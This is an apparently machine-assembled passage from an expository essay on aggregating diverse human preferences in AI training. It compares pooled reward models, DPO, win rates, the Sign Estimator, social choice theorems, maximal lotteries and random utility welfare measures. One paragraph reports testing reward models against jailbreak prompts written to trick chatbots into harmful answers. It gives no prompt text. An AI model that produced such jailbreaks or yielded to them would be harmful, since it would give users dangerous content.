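This argument is about what comparisons can reveal, so it does not show that caring more about the worst off is a mistake. The paper calls the choice of aggregate a social and policy question. Other aggregates would be possible if we had information that fixed a common zero. The argument also assumes a common unit, because it gives every type the same choice curve. If the curves differed in steepness by unknown amounts, even the simple average would be undefined.

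### Why direct preference optimisation misses it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model. It turns around the formula for the idealised result of training, so that the language model's probabilities before training ($\pi_{\text{old}}$) and after it ($\pi$) give the difference in reward between two responses:

$$r(a) - r(b) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(b)}$$

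DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the recorded votes are as probable as possible.

For a mixed population, the left-hand side should be the difference in *average* reward. But the votes follow the average of the users' logistic curves, so DPO makes the same substitution as the pooled fit and produces a Borda ranking. In one of the paper's examples, three types of user are equally common. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. DPO still ranks medium summaries first, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with either long or short ones.

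Shirali and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds a term for how much users disagree about each pair:

$$p_{ab} \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Here Δ is a user's difference in reward between the two responses, and Δ̄ is its mean. We can estimate the variance of Δ from pairs of votes by the same person but not from anonymous votes, at least with the usual kinds of estimator. The approximation works well when disagreement is moderate but can fail when it is large. For B against C in the running example, it gives B a win rate of 79%, compared with a true rate of 81% and 87% from the uncorrected formula. For A against B, where the groups are nine points apart, it gives A a win rate of 92%, but the true rate is 51%.

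The second remedy has one member of every type judge each pair and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If Bradley-Terry users vote independently, the odds of a unanimous vote for *a* rather than for *b* are *e* raised to the sum of the users' reward differences. That sum is the number of types times the average difference, and the average is what the developer wants. This method needs a lot of data because unanimous verdicts can be rare. If seven majority users and three minority users judged A against C, all ten would agree about three times in a million. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss function of this direct kind that reliably finds the right answer must discard the split verdicts.

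The researchers tested the second remedy on Llama-3-8B, a small open language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get enough unanimous verdicts, they redrew the simulated votes until all three types agreed, which no one could do with real people. The ordinary reward model's 89.6% also shows that pooled fitting often gets the order right. Where developers can identify user types, the paper suggests a more practical method, which is to fit a reward model to each type and average the outputs.

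### The Sign Estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover average utility without knowing who cast which vote. They first consider the ordinary fit, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution. The fitted weights are then proportional to an average of users' own weights, in which each user counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. That variance is about 0.25 for a user who is close to 50–50 on a pair and about 0.02 for one who votes 98–2, so people with strong and settled views count least.

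The Sign Estimator replaces the usual loss with a count of the votes that the scores mispredict, regardless of the size of each error. This makes the scores follow the majority on every pair as far as possible. The majority is a good guide to average utility if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every user who departs from the average in one direction, another departs equally in the other. The pooled vote is then above 50% exactly when the average utility difference is positive.

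To measure the gains, Aouad and colleagues used 200 simulated personas built from real people's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another, on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted utility weights to each persona and treated the average weights as the truth. The ordinary fit pointed 63° away from this average and ranked 12–13% of pairs differently. The Sign Estimator reduced these figures to 41° and 8%. It also did better than an algorithm that sorted users into groups by their voting records.

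The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. But they were fairly alike, differing by ten percentage points on a typical pair, and a single language model simulated all of them. An error of 41° is also still large. The theory guarantees only that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it could take eight times as much data.

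Symmetry fails in the cases that matter most for minorities, where many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. In the running example, a majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so the Sign Estimator ranks A first. The ordinary fit ranks B first, as average utility does. Outside the linear model, the Sign Estimator also guarantees only the right order, not the right distances between scores, so averaging its scores over prompts would still be risky.

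### Learning a distribution of rewards

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which keeps disagreement visible by giving each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns the probability of each of several fixed reward levels. Both adjust these distributions to make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

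The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters were instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained a model on both sets of votes without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed, then measured the share of variation in reward that the text of a response could explain. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness votes, 0.77 on the harmlessness votes and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower share on the combined votes indicates that the method detected the conflict without the labels.

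The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined votes preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with fixed levels preferred it 32% of the time when the researchers scored each response by the mean of its distribution, but only 13% when they used the bottom 1% instead. Accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The protection came from caution about disputed responses, and that caution is a value judgement that did not come from the votes.

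A learned distribution may differ from the real distribution of users' utilities. To predict a vote, the method draws a reward for each response independently, as if one person had judged A and another had judged B. With the true utilities from the running example and raters who make no mistakes, this calculation gives A a 49% win rate over B, but the real rate is 70%.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons cannot show the absolute size of the disagreement. They add two yes-or-no labels per response, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If a response clears a bar at 4 for 84% of users and a bar at 6 for 50%, a normal distribution must have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2. The method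 outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with split votes. But the labels came from other reward models and language-model judges, so they could not show how widely users differed.

The bell curve is doubtful too. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that when several people judged the same response, their judgements often formed clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around a mean. It therefore fits distributions that can have several peaks. If a response like A is worth 6 to most people and 0 to the rest, a bell curve with the same mean and variance would wrongly imply that many users value it somewhere in between.

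### When every rater prefers the lower-scoring response

The calculations so far let each response have its own score. A reward model that has to weigh features of the text can go against a unanimous preference, as a small example shows.

A reward model might score responses on just two features, detail and warmth. For two thirds of raters, each unit of detail is worth 1 and each unit of warmth is worth 3. For the remaining third, each unit of either is worth -1. Most comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit of one feature, and each time two thirds of raters prefer the response with more of it. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives both features the same weight, 0.69.

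Suppose someone revises a response by removing one unit of detail and adding half a unit of warmth. The larger group gains 0.5, because warmth matters more to it. The smaller group also gains 0.5, because it gets less of what it dislikes overall. Every rater prefers the revision, but its reward score falls by 0.35. The model could have ranked the revision higher with weights of 0.3 for detail and 0.9 for warmth. Fitting doesn't produce those weights because they predict the far more common one-feature comparisons less well. Even if one comparison in 21 is between the revision and the original, and the revision always wins, it still scores 0.06 lower.

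Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference even when every rater compares every pair. They place a near-copy beside each of three responses, so that a unanimous preference between one response and its copy has almost no effect on the fit. The result covers a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. Majority labels do not solve the problem, because every rule that uses only majority verdicts can also violate unanimity if the reward must be a weighted sum of features. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping any response that would make it impossible for a weighted sum to respect the unanimous preferences. This rule works only if each rater's own ranking fits a weighted sum.

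*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that the failure also occurs in more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. The examples grow with the model, and the one for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 responses. The paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences are equally large. Choosing which comparisons to collect is therefore a possible remedy, though real datasets are far less even.

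Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and penalise the weighted sum for each unanimous or majority verdict it contradicts. On a dataset that recorded each annotator's labels, their method produced 16% fewer such contradictions than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

None of these results shows how often a large reward model, which learns its features along with their weights, contradicts a unanimous preference. When there are many raters, they rarely all agree on a pair. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the problem more pressing when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be better than the alternative on all three and still receive the lower score.

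## The case for majority preference without utilities

The examples so far judge win rates by average utility, but a defender of win rates can reject that standard. They could argue that comparisons reveal only which option each person prefers, while averaging utilities also requires a judgement, which can't be derived from the votes, about how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. On this view, each person should count once, so the right measure of how well an option serves a group is the share of people who prefer it.

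According to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality*, Jonathan Riley proposed in 1990 that simple majority rule is the best rendering of utilitarianism when nobody can compare utilities between people. His proposal came close to the whole argument. Other writers have defended single steps of it, often for different reasons.

### What comparisons can support

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which ways of scoring a language model depend only on comparison data, and they impose two conditions. First, if there is a single prompt, and the model always gives one response to it while its opponent, called the anchor, always gives another, the score must be a strictly increasing function *h* of the probability that raters prefer the model's response. Second, the score must weight responses by their frequency. If a model gives one response 60% of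 the time and another 40% of the time, its score must be 60% of the score for always giving the first plus 40% of the score for always giving the second. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of anchor responses.

Only one kind of score meets both conditions:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\,h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0 \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's response and $y_0$ the anchor's, and each 𝔼 is an average weighted by how often the cases occur. The proof splits any mixture into cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. The first condition determines the score in each case, and the second requires averaging those scores. With *h*(*p*) = *p*, the result is an ordinary win rate.

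The theorem leaves *h* and the anchor open, so it does not single out the ordinary win rate. In the three-chatbot example, if the anchor is A, B or C a third of the time each and a chatbot's match with itself counts as half a win, A's win rate is 63% and B's is 60%. If *h* squares each probability before averaging, B comes first, by 0.45 to 0.41. B also comes first if the anchor is always C. Zhang and Ranganath prove that neither choice affects which model is best when a Bradley-Terry model describes the votes. The choices can therefore change the winner only when a Bradley-Terry model does not describe the votes, as often happens when people with different tastes vote together.

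The conditions also assume part of what the defence has to establish. *P* is the share of all raters who prefer a response, so the theorem starts from votes that are already pooled. The win rate within the least satisfied group of raters, for example, is computed entirely from comparisons, but it fails the first condition because it depends on who cast each vote.

Goodin and List make a similar argument about elections. They take the ballot as given and argue that if it collects only one vote from each person, plurality rule, under which the option with the most votes wins, is defensible. But a developer designs its own ballot. It could record who voted or ask for ratings, and even plain comparisons may show something about how strong people's preferences are, if people choose more consistently when they care more.

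*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) gives a practical reason to settle for comparisons. Many developers have a language model rate responses on a numerical scale. Sood reanalysed a public sample of 480 responses that both GPT-4.1-nano, a cheap model, and the stronger GPT-5 had rated. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.39, and 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's ratings were exactly 0.85. Yet when GPT-4.1-nano rated two responses differently, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 74% of the time. If the size of the gap between two ratings is mostly false precision, recording only which response was rated higher loses little information.

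Agreement rose to 85% when both responses answered the same prompt. But that figure comes from only 26 comparisons, and 18 of them involved a model labelled "unhelpful", which the judge always correctly rated lower. The judge was right on four of the other eight. The ratings also came from language models, and intensity can matter even if they measure it poorly. Sood accepts that win rates are not enough for safety thresholds or cost-benefit calculations, and deciding whether to switch 100 people to a chatbot that helps some and hurts others is a cost-benefit calculation.

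### Comparing utilities between people

The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces this view to neoclassical economists such as Lionel Robbins and Vilfredo Pareto.

Dividing every minority user's utilities in the running example by four changes nobody's votes, because each person still ranks the chatbots in the same order. But A now has a higher average utility than B, 4.2 to 4.1. Anyone who says that B is better on average has to explain why the original numbers were the right ones.

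Arrow's version of the premise is stronger than the defence requires. A defender can accept that comparisons between people are meaningful and still insist that they are value judgements that need justification. That is hard to deny, but the justification may sometimes be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this depends on what welfare is. Comparisons are hard to support if welfare is a private feeling, and easier if it is a matter of resources or of what people are able to do. For example, we can see that an answer the user cannot read is a bigger failure than one with a slightly clumsy tone, without knowing what the user feels.

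The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between holding an election and judging which outcome is better for people. Election officials may have no way to collect more than rankings, but someone judging welfare may use whatever evidence about it is available. A leaderboard collects votes much as an election does, but people often use it to judge welfare.

### Counting each person once

Equal votes have distinguished supporters. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite the jurist Hans Kelsen, who in 1955 made equal suffrage part of the definition of a democratic election, and the political scientist Robert Dahl, who put equal votes first among five criteria for democracy. The best-known formal argument is a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. May considered a group choosing between two options, where everyone votes for one of them and the decision can be either option or a tie. The theorem uses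 four conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a decision for every possible combination of votes.
- *Anonymity*: if people swap votes with one another, the decision stays the same.
- *Neutrality*: if everyone changes sides, the decision changes sides too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if some voters switch to an option and nobody else changes, a decision for that option stands and a tie becomes a win for it.

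Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Suppose the number of voters is even. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. If the votes split evenly and everyone switches sides, these numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one voter then switches, the side that gains the vote wins by positive responsiveness, and further switches to that side cannot undo this. A similar argument covers odd numbers.

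May's theorem gives only limited support to win rates. It applies to choices between two options, so it doesn't justify averaging results over a pool of opponents. It also concerns only which option wins. Majorities of 51% and 99% lead to the same decision, and the theorem doesn't show that the option with 99% support does people more good. Its conditions aren't always desirable either. A jury's presumption of innocence violates neutrality, as would a developer's policy of replacing a model that people rely on only if 60% of them prefer the new one.

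The Rae-Taylor theorem connects majority rule with welfare. Suppose each voter gets a utility of 1 if the group's decision matches their vote and 0 otherwise. If each voter is equally likely in advance to prefer either of the two options, majority rule maximises every voter's expected utility. It also maximises total utility on this scale, because the total is the number of voters who get their way. An option's average utility is then its head-to-head win rate, so if 70% of voters prefer A to B, choosing A gives an average utility of 0.7.

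A defender of win rates needs this result, and it depends on scoring each voter's outcome as one or zero, which gives every voter the same stake in the decision. For the result to hold for each individual, people's preferences must also vary independently. If the same 30% of users always want the opposite of what the other 70% want, they lose every vote under majority rule, even if no one can predict beforehand how each vote will go.

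In practice, win rates count comparisons rather than people. Someone who casts a hundred votes has a hundred times the influence of someone who casts one, and someone who has given up on chatbots has none. A platform could equalize influence among voters by giving each user the same total weight. A defender of win rates might prefer to keep the unequal weights because heavy users have more at stake, but this would mean weighting people by their stakes instead of counting them equally.

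### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem concerns three or more options. Arrow looked for a rule that would turn the rankings of two or more people into one ranking for the group, and set five conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent individual rankings.
- *Ordering*: the group's ranking is complete and transitive, so if it places *x* at least as high as *y*, and *y* at least as high as *z*, it places *x* at least as high as *z*.
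- *Weak Pareto principle*: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule meets all five conditions. This does not mean that group choices are meaningless or that all rules are equally bad. Head-to-head majorities meet every condition except ordering, while mean win rates always produce an ordering but violate independence. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red's lead over blue depends on where people rank green.

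The impossibility also disappears if people's preferences have enough in common. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences never cycle when this holds. The rankings in the running example are single-peaked with the chatbots in the order A, B, C. Preferences about answer length alone might be single-peaked too, but when people care about length, tone and caution at once, there may be no such order.

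Arrow's theorem is a better argument for adding up utilities than against it, though it is sometimes read as a warning against doing so. The impossibility depends on refusing to compare people's utilities. Sen showed in 1970 that giving each person a numerical utility scale does not help if the scales cannot be compared, but even a limited comparison is enough to avoid the impossibility. Ranking options by average utility meets all of Arrow's other conditions and requires comparing only people's gains and losses, not their overall levels of welfare.

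### Unequal stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. They therefore reject equal votes as a general principle but accept them when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is true of general elections.

They prove that if each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake in the pair of options at hand, the weighted majority always favours the option with the higher total. Their theorem allows for totals that give extra weight to the badly off, but plain utilities are enough to see how it works in the running example:

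| Pair | Weighted votes for the first | Weighted votes for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 8 = 240 | B |
| A and C | 70 × 2 = 140 | 30 × 4 = 120 | A |
| B and C | 70 × 1 + 30 × 4 = 190 | 0 | B |

The weighted vote ranks B first, then A, then C, which is the order by average utility. The weights must be recalculated for each pair, because a minority user has twice as much at stake between A and B as between A and C. Weighted majorities cannot cycle, because they rank the options by total utility.

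The same arithmetic gives the conditions under which an unweighted majority gets the right answer. Let *p* be the share of people who prefer A to B, $d_A$ the average stake of those people, and $d_B$ the average stake of those who prefer B. Choosing A gives the higher total utility when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{d_B}{d_A}$$

A 70–30 majority picks the better option unless the losing side has, on average, more than 2.33 times (70/30) as much at stake. In the example, the ratio of stakes is 8. Large majorities are fairly safe by this test, but a small difference in stakes can overturn a close result. A 22-point lead on Arena means a win rate of about 53%, which would be reversed if the losing side's average stake were only 13% higher.

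Defenders of equal votes can reply that nobody knows the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that people often know roughly how much a decision matters to someone without knowing how that person would vote. A chatbot company can guess that an answer about drug interactions matters more to a patient than to a curious student, but it still needs their votes to learn which answer each prefers. When the choice is between two summaries of the same meeting, the company has no reason to think either side cares more, so equal votes are reasonable.

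Another worry is that people would exaggerate their stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by human flourishing and tie that measure to a theory of justice, so they say strong feelings alone do not earn extra power. This makes exaggeration less useful, but someone then has to decide which interests count, which defenders of majority rule had hoped to avoid. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes faces serious objections, and they propose a rival one.

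Voluntary voting may give some extra weight to people with more at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 60% majority with little at stake and a 40% minority with a lot. If everyone in the minority votes and fewer than two thirds of the majority do, the minority wins. This could also happen on public leaderboards, which rely on volunteers. But users may skip a vote because they are busy or because neither answer was useful, and the stakes could be highest in the second case.

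Judging by majority preference without weighing stakes still involves comparing people. Someone who says that A serves the 100 users better than B because 70 of them prefer it is saying that the gains to the 70 outweigh the losses to the 30, with every stake set to the same value. Since this defence of majority preference starts from an objection to such comparisons, its defenders need to justify making this one.

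A defender of win rates can admit that they assume everyone has equal stakes, and argue that this is the best guess when nothing is known about who cares more. If stakes are unrelated to which side people are on, the majority's choice has the higher expected total welfare. This is a good reply until there is evidence that one side has more to lose, and then the guess should change.

The alternative is to stop claiming that win rates measure welfare and defend them as a fair procedure, in which equal votes express equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt even this, because they think it disrespectful to let people who barely care outvote someone with a great deal to lose. Even if the procedure is fair, it can leave people worse off overall. A developer could therefore learn from a high win rate that a model had won fairly, but not how well it serves people.

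### When majorities cycle

Equal stakes would not remove every difficulty, because majority preferences can go round in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose 100 users rank three new responses, X, Y and Z:

- 40 users rank them X, Y, Z.
- 35 users rank them Y, Z, X.
- 25 users rank them Z, X, Y.

X beats Y by 65 votes to 35, Y beats Z by 75 to 25, and Z beats X by 60 to 40. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever response the developer picks, a majority would prefer a specific alternative.

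A Bradley-Terry model cannot represent this cycle, since X's score would have to be higher than Y's, Y's higher than Z's, and Z's higher than X's. Fitting the model still produces scores, which follow the mean win rates of 55% for Y, 52.5% for X and 42.5% for Z. Y therefore ranks first, even though 65% of users prefer X to Y.

How often cycles occur depends on how people's preferences are related. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu and co-authors that with three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that cycles are likely in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally likely, but that small systematic departures from this can make them much rarer. Defenders of majority rule can also point out that most cycles do no harm. If one response beats all the others, a cycle among the others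 does not affect which should win.

### Maximal lotteries

For cycles at the top, the majority view has an answer that needs no utilities. It chooses a random mixture of options, called a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. The calculation starts from the margin matrix, whose entries are the share of people who prefer the row option minus the share who prefer the column option:

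| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Y | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

Two players can play a game in which each secretly names an option. The first player scores the matching entry, which may be negative, and the second scores its opposite, so the game is zero-sum. It resembles rock-paper-scissors, except that some wins are worth more than others. Naming the same option every time is a mistake, because the opponent can name whatever beats it.

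A maximal lottery is a way of mixing the options that does not lose on average to anything the opponent does. Writing *M*(*a*, *b*) for the entries, *p* for the lottery and *q* for any other mixture, the condition is

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\,q(b)\,M(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. In a three-way cycle, it must break even against each option. Breaking even against X requires 0.20 *p*(Z) = 0.30 *p*(Y), and breaking even against Y requires 0.30 *p*(X) = 0.50 *p*(Z). Since the probabilities add to 1, the solution is 50% X, 20% Y and 30% Z. This lottery also breaks even against Z, because 0.50 × 0.20 equals 0.20 × 0.50, so no other response or mixture of responses would beat it in a majority vote on average.

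Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries as a replacement for RLHF. They start from the principle that when a majority ranks an option first, a language model should return it. They also cite Brandl and Brandt's proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomized rule that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions. Randomness is natural in a language model, which already samples its responses, but it is less useful for a leaderboard, because a lottery does not rank the options.

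The probabilities can also be counterintuitive. Y has the highest mean win rate of the three responses but the smallest share of the lottery. If ten of the 40 users in the first group had originally ranked the responses X, Z, Y, the lottery would have been 37.5% X, 25% Y and 37.5% Z. When those ten users move Y above Z, Y's share falls to 20% and X's share rises, although nobody has changed their opinion of X. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so stronger support for Y over Z raises X's share.

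Duplicate options are less of a problem for the lottery than for mean win rates. Adding an exact copy of one option leaves the lottery essentially unchanged, but Halpern and colleagues caution that a near copy can still change it, no matter how similar the two options are.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it everything. The margin matrix for the running example is

| | A | B | C |
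|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | −0.40 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0 |

A player who names A never loses, and one who names anything else loses 0.40 whenever the opponent names A. The maximal lottery is therefore 100% A, and it would be the same if A were 80 points worse than B for each minority user instead of eight. Maximal lotteries randomise only when majority preferences don't settle the contest, so they don't give minorities a share of the outcome in proportion to their numbers.

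Small changes near an even split can have large effects. In the version of the example where users sometimes slip, A beats B by only 51.2% to 48.8%, and the lottery is still 100% A. If A's share dropped just below half, the lottery would switch to 100% B. (Halpern and colleagues nonetheless report that, among rules that see only anonymous votes, it has the best worst-case guarantee on average utility when raters are highly consistent.)

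### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced in 2023, turns this game into a training method. In place of a reward model that scores one response at a time, it uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a rater is to prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. The players are now language models, and each one's payoff is the probability that a rater prefers its response. The aim is to find

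$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

or, in words, the language model π whose win rate against its toughest opponent π′ is as high as possible. Nobody can list every possible response and solve for the answer directly, so developers approximate it by self-play, training the model against opponents made from its own earlier versions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal solution for a given prompt is a maximal lottery.

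Zhang and Ranganath treat Nash learning as one member of a family of win-rate games, the one in which *h* leaves the probabilities unchanged. Other choices of *h* give games in which one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, and they see no reason to rule those out. They also found that methods which optimise win rates directly do worse in practice than the theory suggests, because they are hard to train. The success of the optimisation predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

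As in RLHF, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose again that A, B and C are responses to one prompt, that users always choose the response they prefer, and that the starting model gives each response a probability of one third. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1, the game's equilibrium is about 80% A, 14% B and 5% C. As λ shrinks, A's share approaches 100%, and the 30 minority users almost always receive A, which is worth nothing to them.

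## What random utility theory adds

People often change their answer when asked the same question again, and they do so more often when the two options are nearly equal for them. Economists and psychologists who use random utility theory to study inconsistent choices therefore treat how often a person's choice varies as evidence of how strong their preference is. This conflicts with the defence of win rates without utilities, which assumes that a comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much.

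### Strength of preference from inconsistent choices

A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility for a person and adds a random term that changes from one occasion to the next. The person picks whichever option has the higher total. Random terms easily overturn a small gap in fixed utility and rarely overturn a large one. If they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the chance *p* of picking *a* over *b* is $\sigma(\beta[u(a)-u(b)])$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula for one person. Solving for the gap gives

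$$u(a) - u(b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With β at 1, a majority user in the three-chatbot example picks A over B 73% of the time, which implies a gap of one point, and A over C 88% of the time, which implies a gap of two. Repeated choices therefore show that B is halfway between A and C for that user, while a ranking would show only their order.

The formula reflects a well-established pattern in which people make fewer errors as the difference between two options grows. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. Mosteller and Nogee found the same pattern in choices between gambles in 1951. Strong preferences are hard to measure this way, though, because errors become rare. A minority user picks the option they like less about once in 56 choices between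 B and C, where the gap is four points, and once in 3,000 between A and B, where it is eight. Telling those two gaps apart would require the same rater to repeat each comparison many times.

Inconsistency also changes the win rate, and in this example it helps.

| Choice sharpness | Majority users who pick A over B | Minority users who pick A over B | A's win rate over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 70% |
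| β = 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 51% |
| β = 0.3 | 57% | 8% | 43% |
| β = 0.1 | 52% | 31% | 46% |

B has the higher average utility, and it wins at any β below about 0.91. The reason is that the logistic curve is almost straight near 50%:

$$p_{AB} \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{4}\,\big[U(A)-U(B)\big]$$

With β at 0.1 and an average utility gap of −1.7, the linear approximation gives a win rate of 45.75%, and the exact figure is 46.05%. Under this approximation, each person moves the win rate in proportion to the difference in utility between the two options for them. Mean win rates also roughly preserve the relative distances between options in average utility. A is 11% of the way from C to B in average utility and 13% of the way in mean win rate.

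So a win rate measures welfare best when every voter is almost equally likely to choose either option. But the signal is then weak. With a 46% win rate, it takes roughly 600 votes for a 95% confidence interval to exclude a tie. The win rate alone also doesn't show which row of the table applies.

### The log-sum

Economists have used random utility models since the 1970s to predict choices such as whether commuters drive or take the train. *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models* (Small and Rosen, 1981) addressed how much better off a change makes the people choosing. *Consumers' welfare and compensating variation* (Delle Site, de Palma and Kilani, 2021) surveys the methods that grew out of this work.

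Suppose one option improves by a small amount. A person gains only on the occasions when they pick it, so the expected utility of their best option rises by the size of the improvement times the probability of picking that option. Adding up these gains as the option keeps improving gives the total benefit. For logistic choices, that total is the change in the log-sum:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\sum_{j} e^{\beta u(j)}$$

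Here *j* indexes the available options. Apart from a constant, *S* is the expected value of the highest utility among them, including the random terms.

For example, if β is 1 and an option that was level with its only rival improves by one point, its share rises from 50% to 73% and the log-sum rises by 0.62. Transport planners often skip the logarithm and multiply the improvement by the average of the two shares, which also gives 0.62 here. They call this shortcut the rule of a half. In welfare economics, a choice share therefore measures the *rate* at which people benefit when an option improves, not how good the option already is.

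The log-sum measures the value of a set of options from which people choose for themselves. With β at 1, the set of A, B and C is worth 6.41 to each majority user and 8.02 to each minority user, or 6.89 on average. If the set has only one option, the sum has one term and the log-sum equals that option's utility, so A alone is worth 4.2 on average and B alone 5.9. The full set is worth more because users can choose what suits them, and most of the majority's picks go to A while nearly all of the minority's go to B. If a developer trains one model to give one answer, users no longer have that choice, so average utility is the relevant measure.

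Pooled shares can be misleading even when people can choose. When all three chatbots are available, A and B each attract 46.6% of picks. But withdrawing A would lower users' average welfare by 0.77 points, compared with 1.40 for B. Losing an option that a user picks with probability *P* lowers that user's welfare by $-\ln(1-P)/\beta$, which grows steeply as *P* approaches 1. Withdrawing B does more harm because minority users pick it 98% of the time and have no good substitute.

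The formula holds only if the fixed utilities are the same for everyone in the group, so a mixed population needs one log-sum for each type of user. In this example, the pooled scores from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would value the full set at 1.8 points more than C alone, while the true figure is 2.9. The random terms must also stay the same when the set changes and be independent across options. Because they are independent, adding an exact copy of the only option on offer raises the log-sum by 0.69 at β = 1, as though the copy gave users another chance of finding something they liked. Delle Site and colleagues describe a variant, the nested logit, that lets similar options share part of their randomness.

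Transport economists convert the log-sum into money by dividing it by the utility of an extra pound or euro, which they assume is the same whatever a person's income. Fares make this possible because they show what people will pay to save ten minutes. Votes on chatbot answers involve no prices, so the log-sum stays in units of utility that nobody has tied to anything outside the votes.

### Taste or mistake

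The log-sum treats the random term as part of what is good for the person, but the term might instead be error. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that economists have interpreted it as noise in how someone perceives the options, a temporary change of taste, or unobserved differences between people. In the running example, the majority and minority represent lasting differences between people. Variation in a single person's choices could be either error or changing taste, which have different implications for welfare.

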